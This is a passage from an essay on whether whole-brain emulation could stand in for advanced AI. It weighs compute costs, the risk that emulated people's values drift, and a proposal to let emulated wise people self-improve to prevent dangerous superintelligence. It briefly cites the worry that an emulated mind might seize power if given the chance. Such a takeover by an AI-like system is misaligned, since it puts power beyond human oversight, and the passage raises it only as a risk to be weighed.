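Running many emulations wouldn't make up for this. One per cent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. At $40,000 an hour each, they would cost about $17.5 billion a year and do at most 250 years of thinking in that year. A project could hire hundreds of ordinary researchers for a small fraction of that. Simpler models of the brain might bring the cost down, but nobody knows how far scientists could simplify a model without changing the person being emulated.

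Human values are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Antidepressants and lack of sleep can change how people feel and learn, and an emulation whose simulated neurons follow slightly wrong rules might differ from the original person by at least as much. The memo suggests that the first emulated person might be effectively drunk or insane. Bostrom worried instead that even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly if offered the chance to take over the world.

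A reader in the Plan A discussion nonetheless suggested emulating some wise people and trusting them to improve themselves until they could prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. This would give a few people enormous power, and each improvement could change their values. One advantage over training a new AI is that people would have known the originals for decades and could compare the copies with them. That comparison would be most useful before anyone made the copies smarter.

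Emulation also depends on what a pause restricts. If governments dismantled the chip industry, few places would have the 20,000 chips needed to run even one emulated person. Embryo selection needs very little computing, so it could continue even under the strictest limits on chips.
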